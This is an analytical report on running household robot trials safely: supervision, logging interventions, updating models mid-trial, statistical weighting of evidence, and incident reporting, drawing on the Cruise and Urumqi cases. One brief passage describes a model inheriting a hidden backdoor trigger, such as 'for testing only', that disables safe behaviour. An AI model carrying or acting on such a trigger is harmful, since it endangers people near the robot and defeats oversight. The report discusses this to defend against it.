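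### California's rules for remote staff

California distinguishes between people who drive a car from a distance and people who advise it. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets these requirements:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Gives information, advice or new goals while the car drives itself |
| State permit | Yes | No |
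| Driving licence | Valid for that type of vehicle, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No set standard |
| Training | Certified for each type of driving task | Certified for each type of request |

Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. The state sets no maximum number of cars per assistant, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants it needs. The same rules apply after testing, when a company deploys its cars.

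The California DMV originally proposed a permit for assistants as well. It dropped the idea because the car stays in control and because assistants change jobs often, which would make individual permits a burden. The Austin case weakens the first reason, since an assistant's one-word answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

No state licenses people to operate a robot's hands, so the developer would have to certify its own staff. It should certify both teleoperators and advisers separately for each chore, because someone who can guide a robot through folding towels may not know how to guide one carrying hot soup safely across a kitchen.

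### Successes that belong to the operator

Suppose that robots complete 90 of 100 chores, but an operator steers them for part of 40 of those, so they complete only 50 on their own. The 90% figure may interest someone buying a cleaning service, but it is not evidence that the robots can work unsupervised in stage 5.

Safety figures need the same correction. If operators steer for 30% of the trial's 52,000 robot-hours, the model controls the robots for only 36,400. If no serious injury occurs in those hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 8.2 serious injuries per 100,000 hours, instead of 5.8. Even this estimate favors the robot, because operators take over at difficult moments. Staff should count any chore with a takeover as a failure of autonomy.

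Developers have little incentive to publish these numbers. When Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often remote staff help their cars, all seven refused to say. An earlier letter from the office mentions a former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, although the company had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two figures may count different things. A trial protocol can avoid such disputes by defining an intervention in advance and requiring the developer to publish the count.

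### What to log

The robot should record every change of control automatically, with the time, the chore, the person who took over and how long they kept control. The supervisor adds the reason. One week's log for the full fleet might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Total robot-hours | 2,000 |
| Hours under human control | 300 (15%) |
| Interventions | 510, or 0.3 per hour of autonomous operation |
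| Reason: immediate danger | 34, or one every 50 autonomous hours |
| Reason: precaution | 50 |
| Reason: failed or stuck chore | 240 |
| Reason: the robot asked for help | 170 |
| Reason: lost connection | 16 |

The developer has to publish the share of time under human control together with the intervention rate. Otherwise it could lower the rate by having operators do every difficult chore from the start. It should also report both figures for each chore, because a robot may rarely need help with towels but need it constantly with dishes.

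The California DMV used to require companies to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones, but concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a failure of the driving system. A robot trial should still record precautionary takeovers, because some of those 50 cases may turn out to be near misses. Someone independent of the developer should watch a sample of the clips and check the recorded reasons, since an embarrassing mistake can easily be labelled a precaution.

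Intervention counts also depend on who is supervising. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to do so. If one supervisor stops the robot twice as often as another, a change in the rota could be mistaken for a change in the robot's performance. All supervisors should therefore judge the same set of recorded scenes before the trial.

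## Letting robots learn and change during the trial

Every time a supervisor takes over, the log records a mistake that the developer would like to train the robot not to repeat. The developer could do this during the trial, but the earlier evidence would then come from a somewhat different robot. The risk depends on whether the developer lets each robot remember its own home, retrains the model shared by the whole fleet, or lets robots learn by trial and error.

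### Remembering one home

A robot with a memory stores notes, images or records of past attempts and feeds the relevant ones into its model along with the current camera images. This added input changes the robot's behaviour without changing the model. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that receives a history of its own attempts and their scores, which improved its success rate in simulation and on real robots without retraining.

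Memory can prevent accidents. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids gripping a container by its lid because it remembers that someone has loosened it. But a memory can be wrong. If a resident moves the drain cleaner to the shelf where the juice used to be, the robot may bring the wrong bottle. A teenager could tell the robot that carrying hot tea past the baby is fine in this house, and it might store that as a household preference. Gong and colleagues count memory among the supporting systems through which attackers can reach a robot.

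After three months, the trial would have one model and 100 different memories, so tests on a robot with an empty memory would no longer show how any robot in a home behaves. The developer can limit this problem by letting memories add restrictions but never remove them, and by keeping the speed cap and other limits outside the model, where no memory can alter them. With the residents' permission, staff can also load the memories from a few homes into the robot in the mock home and repeat the safety tests.

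### Retraining the fleet's model

The developer collects recordings from many robots, trains the model further on them, and sends the updated model to every home. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did this with up to 96 two-armed robots working at tables. People first trained the model with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised by themselves, and the model learned to copy their successful attempts. When a robot failed, a program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trained more often on those moments.

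Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. For packing a phone and its accessories into a box, it rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had supplied no training data, which makes the result more convincing. However, when only eight robots collected data, retraining made the model worse at packing phones and assembling a stool.

Operators labelled each attempt only as a success or a failure. If a household developer did the same, an attempt in which a robot folded a towel but brushed a child with its elbow would be labelled a success, and retraining on it could teach the whole fleet to repeat the contact. The developer should therefore exclude every attempt that includes a near miss or a hard contact from the training data.

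Under the consent rules, the developer also cannot train on footage from a home until eight weeks after the household finishes, so the first home's recordings become available only after week 34 of a 42-week trial. Until then, the developer has to retrain mainly on recordings from the mock home.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this used at the company Physical Intelligence. People marked each of a robot's attempts at a task as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A separate neural network learned to predict how many more steps the robot needed to finish. The researchers used its predictions to label each action as good or bad, but counted every human correction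 as good. They trained the model controlling the robot on all the labelled actions, then asked it to produce good ones.

On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robots more than doubled their successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot system made espresso for 13 hours straight. On box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second.

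The safety limits during this learning were modest. The robots were pairs of stationary arms, and an expert monitored some of the attempts. The researchers describe the exploration as "largely greedy", meaning that the robots mostly kept to the model's existing behaviour with some random variation, which makes wild movements less likely. But the score depended only on success and time, with a penalty for every extra step, so a robot could improve its score by moving its arms faster near people.

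Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, updated their model much more often. Sixteen robots practised eight tasks for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of data, and received a new version of the model after every 50 training steps. People could intervene, and the researchers updated only the part of the model that generates movements. The average score reached 0.95, with half marks for steps that needed a second try. On the four longest tasks it reached 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model trained only on demonstrations.

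Those tasks included slicing fruit and pouring hot water, which a household robot should not practise by trial and error near a family. The rapid updates also leave almost no safety record for any one version. Even if one version had run for all 60 hours without a serious injury, that would rule out only rates above one serious injury every 20 hours.

1X plans to have its NEO robot teach itself in the home. The company announced in a press release that NEO could collect its own data and master new skills without human operators (1X, 2026). Its demonstrations included ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair, though the robot's data had contained no examples of either task. 1X did not explain in the release how it would check a new skill before the robot tries it on a customer.

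Sinha and colleagues point out that practice on real robots is expensive and dangerous, and seldom includes the rare events that may matter most. In the invented trial, robots should learn by trial and error only in the mock home, with dummies instead of people and with the limits on speed and force still in place. The updated software should be installed in participants' homes only after it has passed the same tests as any other new version.

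### Why one version's record may not hold for the next

Retraining a robot to fold towels may also change how it approaches a staircase, because the same numerical values can affect both. This makes retraining unlike repairing a car's brakes, which an engineer can be fairly sure won't affect the steering. Sinha and colleagues ask how far developers can specialise a model without weakening its general abilities, and nobody has a reliable answer.

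Suppose a new version of the robot walks closer to people to save time. The trial's thousands of hours without a serious injury came from the old version, which stayed farther away. The developer needs a way to decide how much of that record still applies, and medicine has dealt with related problems.

### How medicine plans for change

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. This rule poorly suits AI software that improves with new data. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

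The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description lists a limited number of specific changes. The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined. The FDA's current version (2025) keeps this structure.

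One of the FDA's examples is a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms, as long as its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original's. A robot developer could plan to improve towel folding, as long as hard contacts do not increase by more than a set margin. The plan would not cover teaching the robot to carry soup, because changes must normally stay within the device's authorised use.

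The protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the one before it. If a developer compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any of them failing a test. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and that they not release a change that fails for reasons they cannot resolve. It asks them to specify whether a change will be the same on every device or adapt to local conditions, as a robot's memory of one home would.

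A manufacturer can test new heart-monitor software by running it on stored heartbeats and seeing which alarms it would have raised. Recordings are less useful for testing a new robot version, because if it moves its arm differently, the rest of the old recording no longer shows what would have happened. Developers can use recordings to help find differences between versions, but they still have to run the robot.

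Adaptive clinical trials show how to change a study without making its results meaningless. Researchers might start with three doses of a drug, check the results halfway through, and drop the dose that works worst. They write down beforehand when they will check the data and how they will respond to each result. Otherwise they could keep making changes until chance produced a good result.

People running drug trials have to correct for repeated checks, as developers do when they use STEP to compare robot versions. With five evenly spaced checks and a 5% risk of error at each, the total risk that a useless drug appears to work is about 14%. Lowering the risk at each check to about 1.6% brings the total back to 5%.

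Some adaptive trials add new drugs partway through. It is safest to compare patients on a new drug with others who joined during the same period, since patients and care may have changed since the trial began. A robot developer should likewise run the old and new versions at the same time, because conditions in a home also change. A robot will meet more guests at Christmas than in February, for example. A drug added late starts with no results of its own, and so should a heavily retrained robot, because it is closer to a new drug than to a new dose of the same one.

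### A procedure for changing the robots

The developer should begin by classifying the change, using a table written before the trial:

| Change | Example | Where the robot restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory within fixed limits | It learns where the towels go | It stays at its current stage |
| A new restriction | Staff lower the speed cap | It stays at its current stage, after a short test |
| Retraining for the same chores | It drops fewer towels | One stage back, beginning in a few homes |
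| A new chore or tool | It starts to carry soup | In the mock home, for that chore |
| A new base model, a new body or a weaker safeguard | It gets stronger arms | In the mock home, for every chore |

If a change fits two rows, the stricter row applies. Going one stage back means a robot working alone gets its remote supervisor back, and a robot with a remote supervisor gets an attendant.

Suppose the developer has retrained the model to tidy toys better. Staff first repeat the fixed tests in the mock home, including those with dummies, power cuts and cleaning products. They add a test for every earlier failure, such as the fall over the rug in week 9, and some scenes the training team has never seen. With ten mock kitchens running at once, the 3,000 cleanings needed to check for toxic gas take about 50 hours. Spending that long is reasonable for a major update, but it would make weekly updates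 impractical.

Tests cannot rule out sabotage. Sinha and colleagues describe how a model could inherit a hidden trigger, so that an ordinary phrase such as "for testing only" switches off safe behaviour. Robots should therefore install only model versions digitally signed by the developer, and the developer should record which data and earlier models went into each version.

Next, three homes receive the new version for four weeks, which gives 240 robot-hours. In the example log, supervisors intervened because of immediate danger once every 50 autonomous hours. At that rate, staff should expect about five such interventions in 240 autonomous hours, or about 19 if the new version is four times as dangerous. A sensible rule is to return to the old version at ten. This rule would withdraw a new version that was just as dangerous as the old one 2.5% of the time, and would keep one that was four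 times as dangerous less than 1% of the time.

A version that was twice as dangerous would go undetected about half the time, so the developer needs a larger comparison before releasing a new version everywhere. Staff choose 20 homes and assign ten at random to each version. Over four weeks, each group supplies 800 robot-hours, which would produce about 16 interventions for danger at the old rate and about 32 at twice that rate. Supervisors should not know which version they are watching, because they might be quicker to stop the new one. If the new version passes, it goes to 30 homes and then to all 100. The developer needs separate stopping rules to detect a slower rise in harm during that release.

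Every updated robot also goes back to the old version after any event that could have caused a class 3 or 4 injury. Each robot should keep that version on board, along with a copy of its memory from before the update, because the old model may not be able to use memories that the new one has stored. Staff should practise the rollback in the mock home and tell residents when their robot has been rolled back, since people get used to the way a robot moves.

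### How much is the old evidence worth?

Suppose the trial has completed its 52,000 hours without a serious injury when the developer makes a major update. A compromise between counting all those hours and counting none is to count each as a fraction of an hour. Counting them in full would assume that the new version is just as safe as the old one, but they are still relevant because the robot has the same body, padding and speed cap.

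Statisticians have a formal version of this, called a power prior. If the serious injury rate is p per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without an injury is about e^(−pT). To give the old evidence a weight w between 0 and 1, they raise this expression to the power w:

(e^(−pT))^w = e^(−p × wT).

The result is the same as for a clean record of wT hours. With a weight of one quarter:

0.25 × 52,000 = 13,000 hours

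3 / 13,000 ≈ 23 serious injuries per 100,000 hours.

The upper bound from the rule of three was 5.8 per 100,000 before the update, so it has quadrupled. Counting old hours at a quarter therefore gives the same bound as assuming that the new version is at most four times as dangerous as the old one.

| Weight | Hours that still count | Upper bound per 100,000 hours | Equivalent assumption about the new version |
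|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000 | 5.8 | No more dangerous |
| 1/2 | 26,000 | 12 | At most twice as dangerous |
| 1/4 | 13,000 | 23 | At most four times as dangerous |
| 1/10 | 5,200 | 58 | At most ten times as dangerous |
| 0 | 0 | None | No assumption |

The developer can check such an assumption against its past updates. If it has released ten and none more than doubled the rate of dangerous interventions, a weight of a quarter looks cautious. But ten is a small sample, and at 95% confidence, as many as one update in four could still more than double the rate. Interventions are also only a surrogate for severe injuries, and an update could change the ratio between them.

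Comparing the two versions in the same mock-home scenes gives more direct evidence. But similar behavior in 99% of scenes doesn't justify a weight of 0.99, because the injuries may come from the other 1%.

A better approach is to weight the hours logged before an update separately for each hazard. Those hours can count almost fully as evidence about whether the padding wears out, because the update did not change the padding. They should count for little as evidence about whether the robot will hand a knife to a toddler, because that depends on the model. For any hazard that could kill and depends mainly on the model, the safest weight is zero, so the safety case has to rely on new tests and separate safeguards.

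Past injuries should count in full, even though past hours are discounted, unless the developer can reproduce an injury's cause and show that the update removed it. If one serious injury had occurred in the 52,000 hours, the power prior would count it as only a quarter of an injury, which would reward the developer for making an update. Counting the whole injury against 13,000 hours gives an upper bound of about 36 serious injuries per 100,000 hours.

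No formula gives the right weight, so someone independent should choose it before seeing the new version's results. The developer should publish the bound for several weights, including zero, so that readers can see how much a safety claim depends on that choice, for example if it holds only at a weight of one half or more.

### Should the developer freeze the model?

The discount is a strong argument for freezing the model during each stage. Counting 52,000 hours as 13,000 throws away 39,000 hours, which the full fleet would need almost 20 weeks to replace. Frequent updates are worse. With an update every four weeks and a weight of a quarter each time, the fleet adds 8,000 hours between updates, but its record can never be worth more than:

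8,000 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 10,700 hours.

The trial could run for ten years without a serious injury and still not rule out a rate of 28 per 100,000 hours. A frozen model would pass that total in less than six weeks. Freezing the model also makes the results easier to interpret, because model changes can no longer affect the number of near misses.

The main objection is that freezing delays safety fixes. If the robot pinches someone's finger in a drawer once every 1,000 hours, there would be two injuries a week across 100 homes. If a corrected model then takes eight weeks to pass through the three homes and then the 20, about 16 people could be hurt while the developer already has a likely solution.

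But the developer can stop these injuries without a new model. That same day, it can use a lock outside the model to prevent all the robots from closing drawers, and it can test the corrected version at the normal pace. If that isn't possible, it can pause the robots. Pausing loses robot-hours and may be a real hardship for a resident who depends on the robot, but it is usually safer than sending an untested model to 100 homes.

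An urgent route for updates should be open only to changes that restrict the robot or close a security hole. Otherwise, the developer would have an incentive to label every improvement a safety fix. Even these urgent changes need a short test, because a lower speed cap, for example, could upset a walking robot's balance.

A more lasting objection is that customers' robots will be updated for years, so a trial of one frozen version describes a product that may soon disappear. Sinha and colleagues recommend evaluating robots continuously, as is standard for self-driving cars. The developer can meet this objection and still keep the freeze by planning one major update between stages and testing the update procedure along with the robot. If the three-home release reveals a fault that did not appear in the mock home, buyers learn something about how the company will handle the next version.

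## Reporting injuries, failures and near misses

If a robot injures someone in one of the 100 homes, the other 99 households need to know, because their robots run the same model. Other developers need to know too, since their robots may have the same weakness. These developers learn about most accidents from the news, which seldom gives enough detail for an engineer to check another robot for the same fault.

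### A kick in Urumqi

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, spun round and kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), many children were watching from close up, and the park had put no barrier between them and the robot. The boy was not seriously injured. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that his parents went to the police and that the park drew criticism for not apologising.

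The video spread around the world, but it does not show who or what started the kick. The parents complained that staff were operating the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a short item from a Russian state outlet. If they were right, an operator may have pressed a button without looking. If the robot was running a fixed routine, it may have drifted towards the children with nobody steering. Better training might prevent the first kind of accident but not the second.

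*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) has a subheading in which engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer.

### What a report has to contain

A trial can avoid such gaps by using the same form for every event. The form starts with the severity class, so that readers can quickly find the serious events, and the software version, so that other owners can check whether they have the same one. The control entry has to distinguish between the model, a fixed routine, a teleoperator and a remote adviser. It should cover the full minute before the event, because a person may have handed over control during that time. The form also records the task, who was present and how far they were from the robot, to show whether the robot was inside its operating domain.

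The sensor record lets someone else check all this. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes a recorder for robots, modelled on an aircraft flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal state. Governments have been slow to require one. Two days after the kick, TVB News reported that a Hong Kong lawmaker had asked whether developers would have to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The minister replied that the government would monitor the technology closely and act as necessary, but did not commit to requiring such records.

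Finally, a report needs robot-hours as a denominator, preferably for the task as well as for the whole trial. In the invented trial, a robot carrying a basket fell over a rug in week 9, after the fleet had run for about 720 robot-hours. If the robots had carried baskets for only 15 of those hours, the rate for that task would be one fall in 15 hours, a serious problem that readers could miss if the report gave only the whole-trial rate of one in 720.

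The table fills in the form for both events. The details of the fall are invented.

| Entry | The kick in Urumqi | The fall over the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity class | Class 1, provisionally; medical findings unknown | Class 0, potential class 3 |
| Robot and software version | Probably a Unitree G1, weighing about 70 pounds; version unknown | Trial robot, version 3 of the model |
| In control | Staff, according to the parents; unconfirmed | The model, for the whole minute before the fall |
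| Task | A spinning kick in a martial-arts show | Carrying a laundry basket |
| People present | A boy within reach and many other children; distances and number of staff unknown | One resident, who had just moved away, and an attendant two metres away |
| Sensor record | Spectators' video; robot's own data unknown | Cameras, joint positions and forces, from one minute before the fall until the robot lay still |
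| Robot-hours | Unknown, as is the number of earlier shows | 720 in the trial, 15 of them carrying a basket |
| Cause | Not established | The robot lifts its feet too little when it carries a basket |
| Action taken | Staff stopped the show; later changes unknown | All ten robots stopped; new test added in the mock home |

The entries for the kick come from several outlets. Koha, a newspaper in Kosovo, reports that the show stopped. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 without qualification, while *Incident 1536*, in the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, says only that it was likely a G1. The first column could show an engineer at another company the need for a barrier, but not what to change in a robot.

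### What Cruise left out

A company may have all these details and still not pass them on. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

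Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings planned to play the video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but in several meetings a bad internet connection interrupted it, and nobody described what the officials were missing. The California DMV said it saw footage only up to the car's first stop and heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging, and Cruise's first written report to the federal road-safety agency left it out.

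Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its employees. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

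Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. Even so, the officials depended on the company to decide which part of the recording mattered. To remove that choice in a robot trial, the robot should automatically send the monitoring board an encrypted copy of its sensor record after any event in class 2 or above. The record should continue until the robot is at rest and nobody is underneath it, because in Cruise's case other developers most needed to know about the seconds after the first impact.

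### Existing duties to report

Cruise's report went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency that since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a standing order. The latest amendment was issued in April 2025 and took effect that June. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains the current version. According to Sidley, a proposed rule that would largely write the order into regulation was still on the federal agenda for spring 2025. In 2026 the agency was instead seeking approval to continue the existing reports for three more years.

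| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated vehicles, serious crashes | The driving system was on within 30 seconds of a crash, and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle needed towing | 5 days after the company learns of it | NHTSA |
| Same order, lesser crashes | Property damage, for example likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | NHTSA |
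| California's additions of April 2026 | System failures, stranded cars, hard braking, more kinds of collision; also miles travelled | None in the announcement; the earlier rules allowed 10 days for a test collision | California DMV |
| US workplace rules | Death | 8 hours | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
| Same | Admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours | OSHA |
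| Same | Other injuries that need more than first aid | 7 days | The employer's own log |
| US consumer-product law | Information that suggests a defect creating a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally no more than 10 working days | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
| US medical-device trials | Serious harm linked to the device that the study plan did not anticipate | 10 working days | FDA, ethics committees and the other investigators |
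| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health and some other harms from a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |

The medical-device rule is the best model for a robot trial because the report goes to everyone running the same study elsewhere. A hospital that has seen an unexpected burn can warn other hospitals before they use the same device.

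### A broken wrist at home and at work

Suppose a trial robot in an American home swings its arm into a visiting plumber and breaks his wrist. A doctor puts the wrist in a cast and sends him home, so staff grade the injury class 2.

The robot is neither a vehicle nor a medical device, so the rules for those do not apply. If the plumber works for a company, his employer may have to log the injury, but it doesn't have to tell OSHA unless a hospital admits him. If he is self-employed, or if the injured visitor is instead the resident's sister, nobody has to log the injury.

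Under consumer-product law, the CPSC counts fractures as serious injuries, but an injury alone doesn't trigger the duty to report. The developer has to judge whether the accident points to a defect or an unreasonable risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't. The developer could also argue that a prototype on loan is not yet a consumer product that it has put into commerce.

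A broken wrist might count as serious harm under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's reporting duty in Article 73 may not apply directly to a household robot, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to a separate route. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to report "without undue delay" accidents that seriously harm someone's health, but only for products already on the market, which a trial robot may not be.

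If the same arm breaks a warehouse packer's wrist, the packer's employer has seven days to log the injury. Consumer-product law does not cover a robot made for industry, and the developer has no duty under the workplace rules unless it employs the packer. It may not even hear about the accident. If the robot injures a delivery driver instead, the driver's own employer logs the injury. An injury to a customer touring the building would not appear in any log.

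In both places, a safety agency might hear about the robot within a day only if the patient needs surgery and a night in hospital. The trial protocol therefore has to set its own requirement to report, and the developer has to include it in the contract with each employer.

Reasonable deadlines would be 24 hours for class 3 and 4 injuries, and five days for class 2 injuries and for near misses that could have been class 3 or 4. Everything else can go into a monthly report. All reports go to the monitoring board, which passes any warning on to every home and workplace in the trial.

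NHTSA used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives three reasons for changing to five days: companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, the agency's own follow-up often began days later, and most companies called the agency at once about notable crashes anyway. Those are good reasons for a regulator with a large caseload. But the invented trial's full fleet runs for about 1,430 robot-hours in five days, all with the same model, so it is worth keeping one person on call at weekends to report an injury as serious as a broken hip within a day.

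NHTSA stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. A robot trial should still require them, because they record how many hours the robots operated, and because three months without a reported near miss in a home may mean a sensor is broken.

### Near misses and the people who see them

None of the duties in the table would cover a household robot that drops a knife beside someone's foot. Near misses in public go unreported too. NDTV describes a robot that tripped, fell and threw kung-fu kicks at nearby performers during a school sports day in Xinjiang, about a month before the kick in Urumqi. A shared report might have persuaded other operators not to let children within reach of a kick, though the two robots may have been different models. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou. The company did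 not reply to questions, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) cites the agency's estimate that each crash report takes about two hours. The invented trial's example log has 34 interventions a week for immediate danger, so full reports on all of them would take 68 hours, nearly a working week for two people. A short form with the class, time, task and video clip should be enough for most interventions. Staff would write a full report when the worst plausible outcome was class 3 or 4, or when the same thing had happened in two homes.

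The larger obstacle to reporting is that the person who saw the near miss may also have caused it. Since 1976, aviation has addressed this with a reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. Attendants and remote operators in a robot trial should be able to report to the monitoring board in the same way, without going through their manager.

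An accident in Xiangyang, China, shows what happens without such a system. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance, and that the family repeatedly asked for the operator's training records but never received them. The accident became widely known only nine months later, by which time three other robot accidents involving the public had made the news. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that the operating company has since settled with the family on undisclosed terms and that the shows continue.

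An operator who expects to be blamed for a near miss has a good reason not to report it. American law forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report injuries, but an employee has only 30 days to complain to OSHA about retaliation, and a resident has no comparable protection. The trial contract should promise that residents will not lose their robot or pay for damage because they reported an incident. The parties to a settlement may keep the amount private, but they should not be allowed to hide how the injury happened.

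### Publication and trade secrets

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three entries confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its approved domain, and the written account of the crash. The public can still learn that a car hit a cyclist in March, but may not learn which version of the software was driving or why the crash happened.

When something goes wrong in a robot trial, other developers most need to know which software version the robot was running, what it was doing and whether it was in an approved area, and what happened, in a written account. The case for keeping the first two secret is weak, because nobody can copy a robot from knowing that it ran version 3 or was carrying a basket in an approved room. A written account could reveal more, such as how the model detects people, but the developer can usually describe what the robot did (for example,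 "The robot did not detect a child sitting behind the sofa") without explaining how the network works.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold material. A video of an injured toddler should go only to the investigators. The developer can publish a written report without names, addresses or images, and the monitoring board can check it against the full record to confirm that it omits nothing important. The board should also decide any dispute about trade secrets before a fixed date, because delay helps the company. US law requires the CPSC to give a manufacturer notice, normally 15 days, before publishing information that identifies the manufacturer's product, and the trial's full fleet would run for almost 4,300 robot-hours in 15 days.

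### Why raw counts punish careful companies

Once the reports are public, people will count them, and this can make developers who detect more incidents look worse. Suppose two developers each run their robots for a total of 52,000 robot-hours and each fleet has 200 near misses. One developer uses force sensors and reviews the video, and finds 180. The other waits for complaints and hears about 40. The careful developer's robots would look 4.5 times as dangerous, and dividing by robot-hours would not help because both fleets ran for the same number of hours.

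NHTSA warns of this problem in its own data. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so the counts can't be converted into crash rates either. California's new requirement to report miles travelled makes it possible to calculate rates, but it doesn't correct for differences in how companies learn about crashes.

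A developer can estimate how much it misses by using two independent ways of finding events. Suppose that over a month the robots' sensors detect 60 bumps, residents write down 40 in their diaries, and 24 appear in both. The sensors caught 24 of the 40 bumps in the diaries, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all bumps, the total was:

60 / 0.6 = 100.

Together the two methods found 76 bumps, so both missed about 24. The number missed is probably higher, because a hard bump is more likely both to trigger the sensor and to annoy a resident, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. Some harm involves no bump. TVB News mentions an elderly woman in Macao who went to hospital after a robot startled her, an incident a force sensor would not have recorded.

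Developers should publish this estimate next to their counts. Anyone comparing companies should rely mainly on class 3 and 4 injuries per robot-hour, because injuries such as a broken hip are hard to overlook. If customers or regulators rank developers by near misses, a developer can most easily improve its rank by switching off a sensor so that fewer near misses are recorded.

Without a count of shows, a rise in reported accidents can also be mistaken for a rise in risk. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows also grew tenfold, injuries could increase fivefold even as the risk at each show halved.

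### Present registries

Several public registries collect reports of robot accidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database has a human editor, and its entry on the Urumqi kick carefully states that the cause was not established. But the entry is based on five media reports, one of them an article about insurance, so it does not include the software version or the robot's own data.

An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), attributes a robot's blow to a child's face to "AI malfunction" because the robot failed to detect the child. But the dancing robot may have had no system for detecting children, in which case nothing malfunctioned and the fault lay in letting the child stand so close.

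Counting the monitor's entries would also be misleading. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) combines an injury in Chengdu and an unrelated fall on a stage in Shenzhen in one entry. OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* records the opening of preorders as a hazard, although nobody had been harmed.

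The Machine Record, a register of incidents with commercial robots, has the strictest rules on sources. It requires either an official document or news reports from two independent websites, and companies may publish a reply. Its entry *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* draws on an OSHA record of a death in 2018. A worker adjusted a sensor, watched three robots complete two cycles safely, and stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle. This sequence is useful for writing safety procedures, but the entry omits the robot's model and hours of operation.

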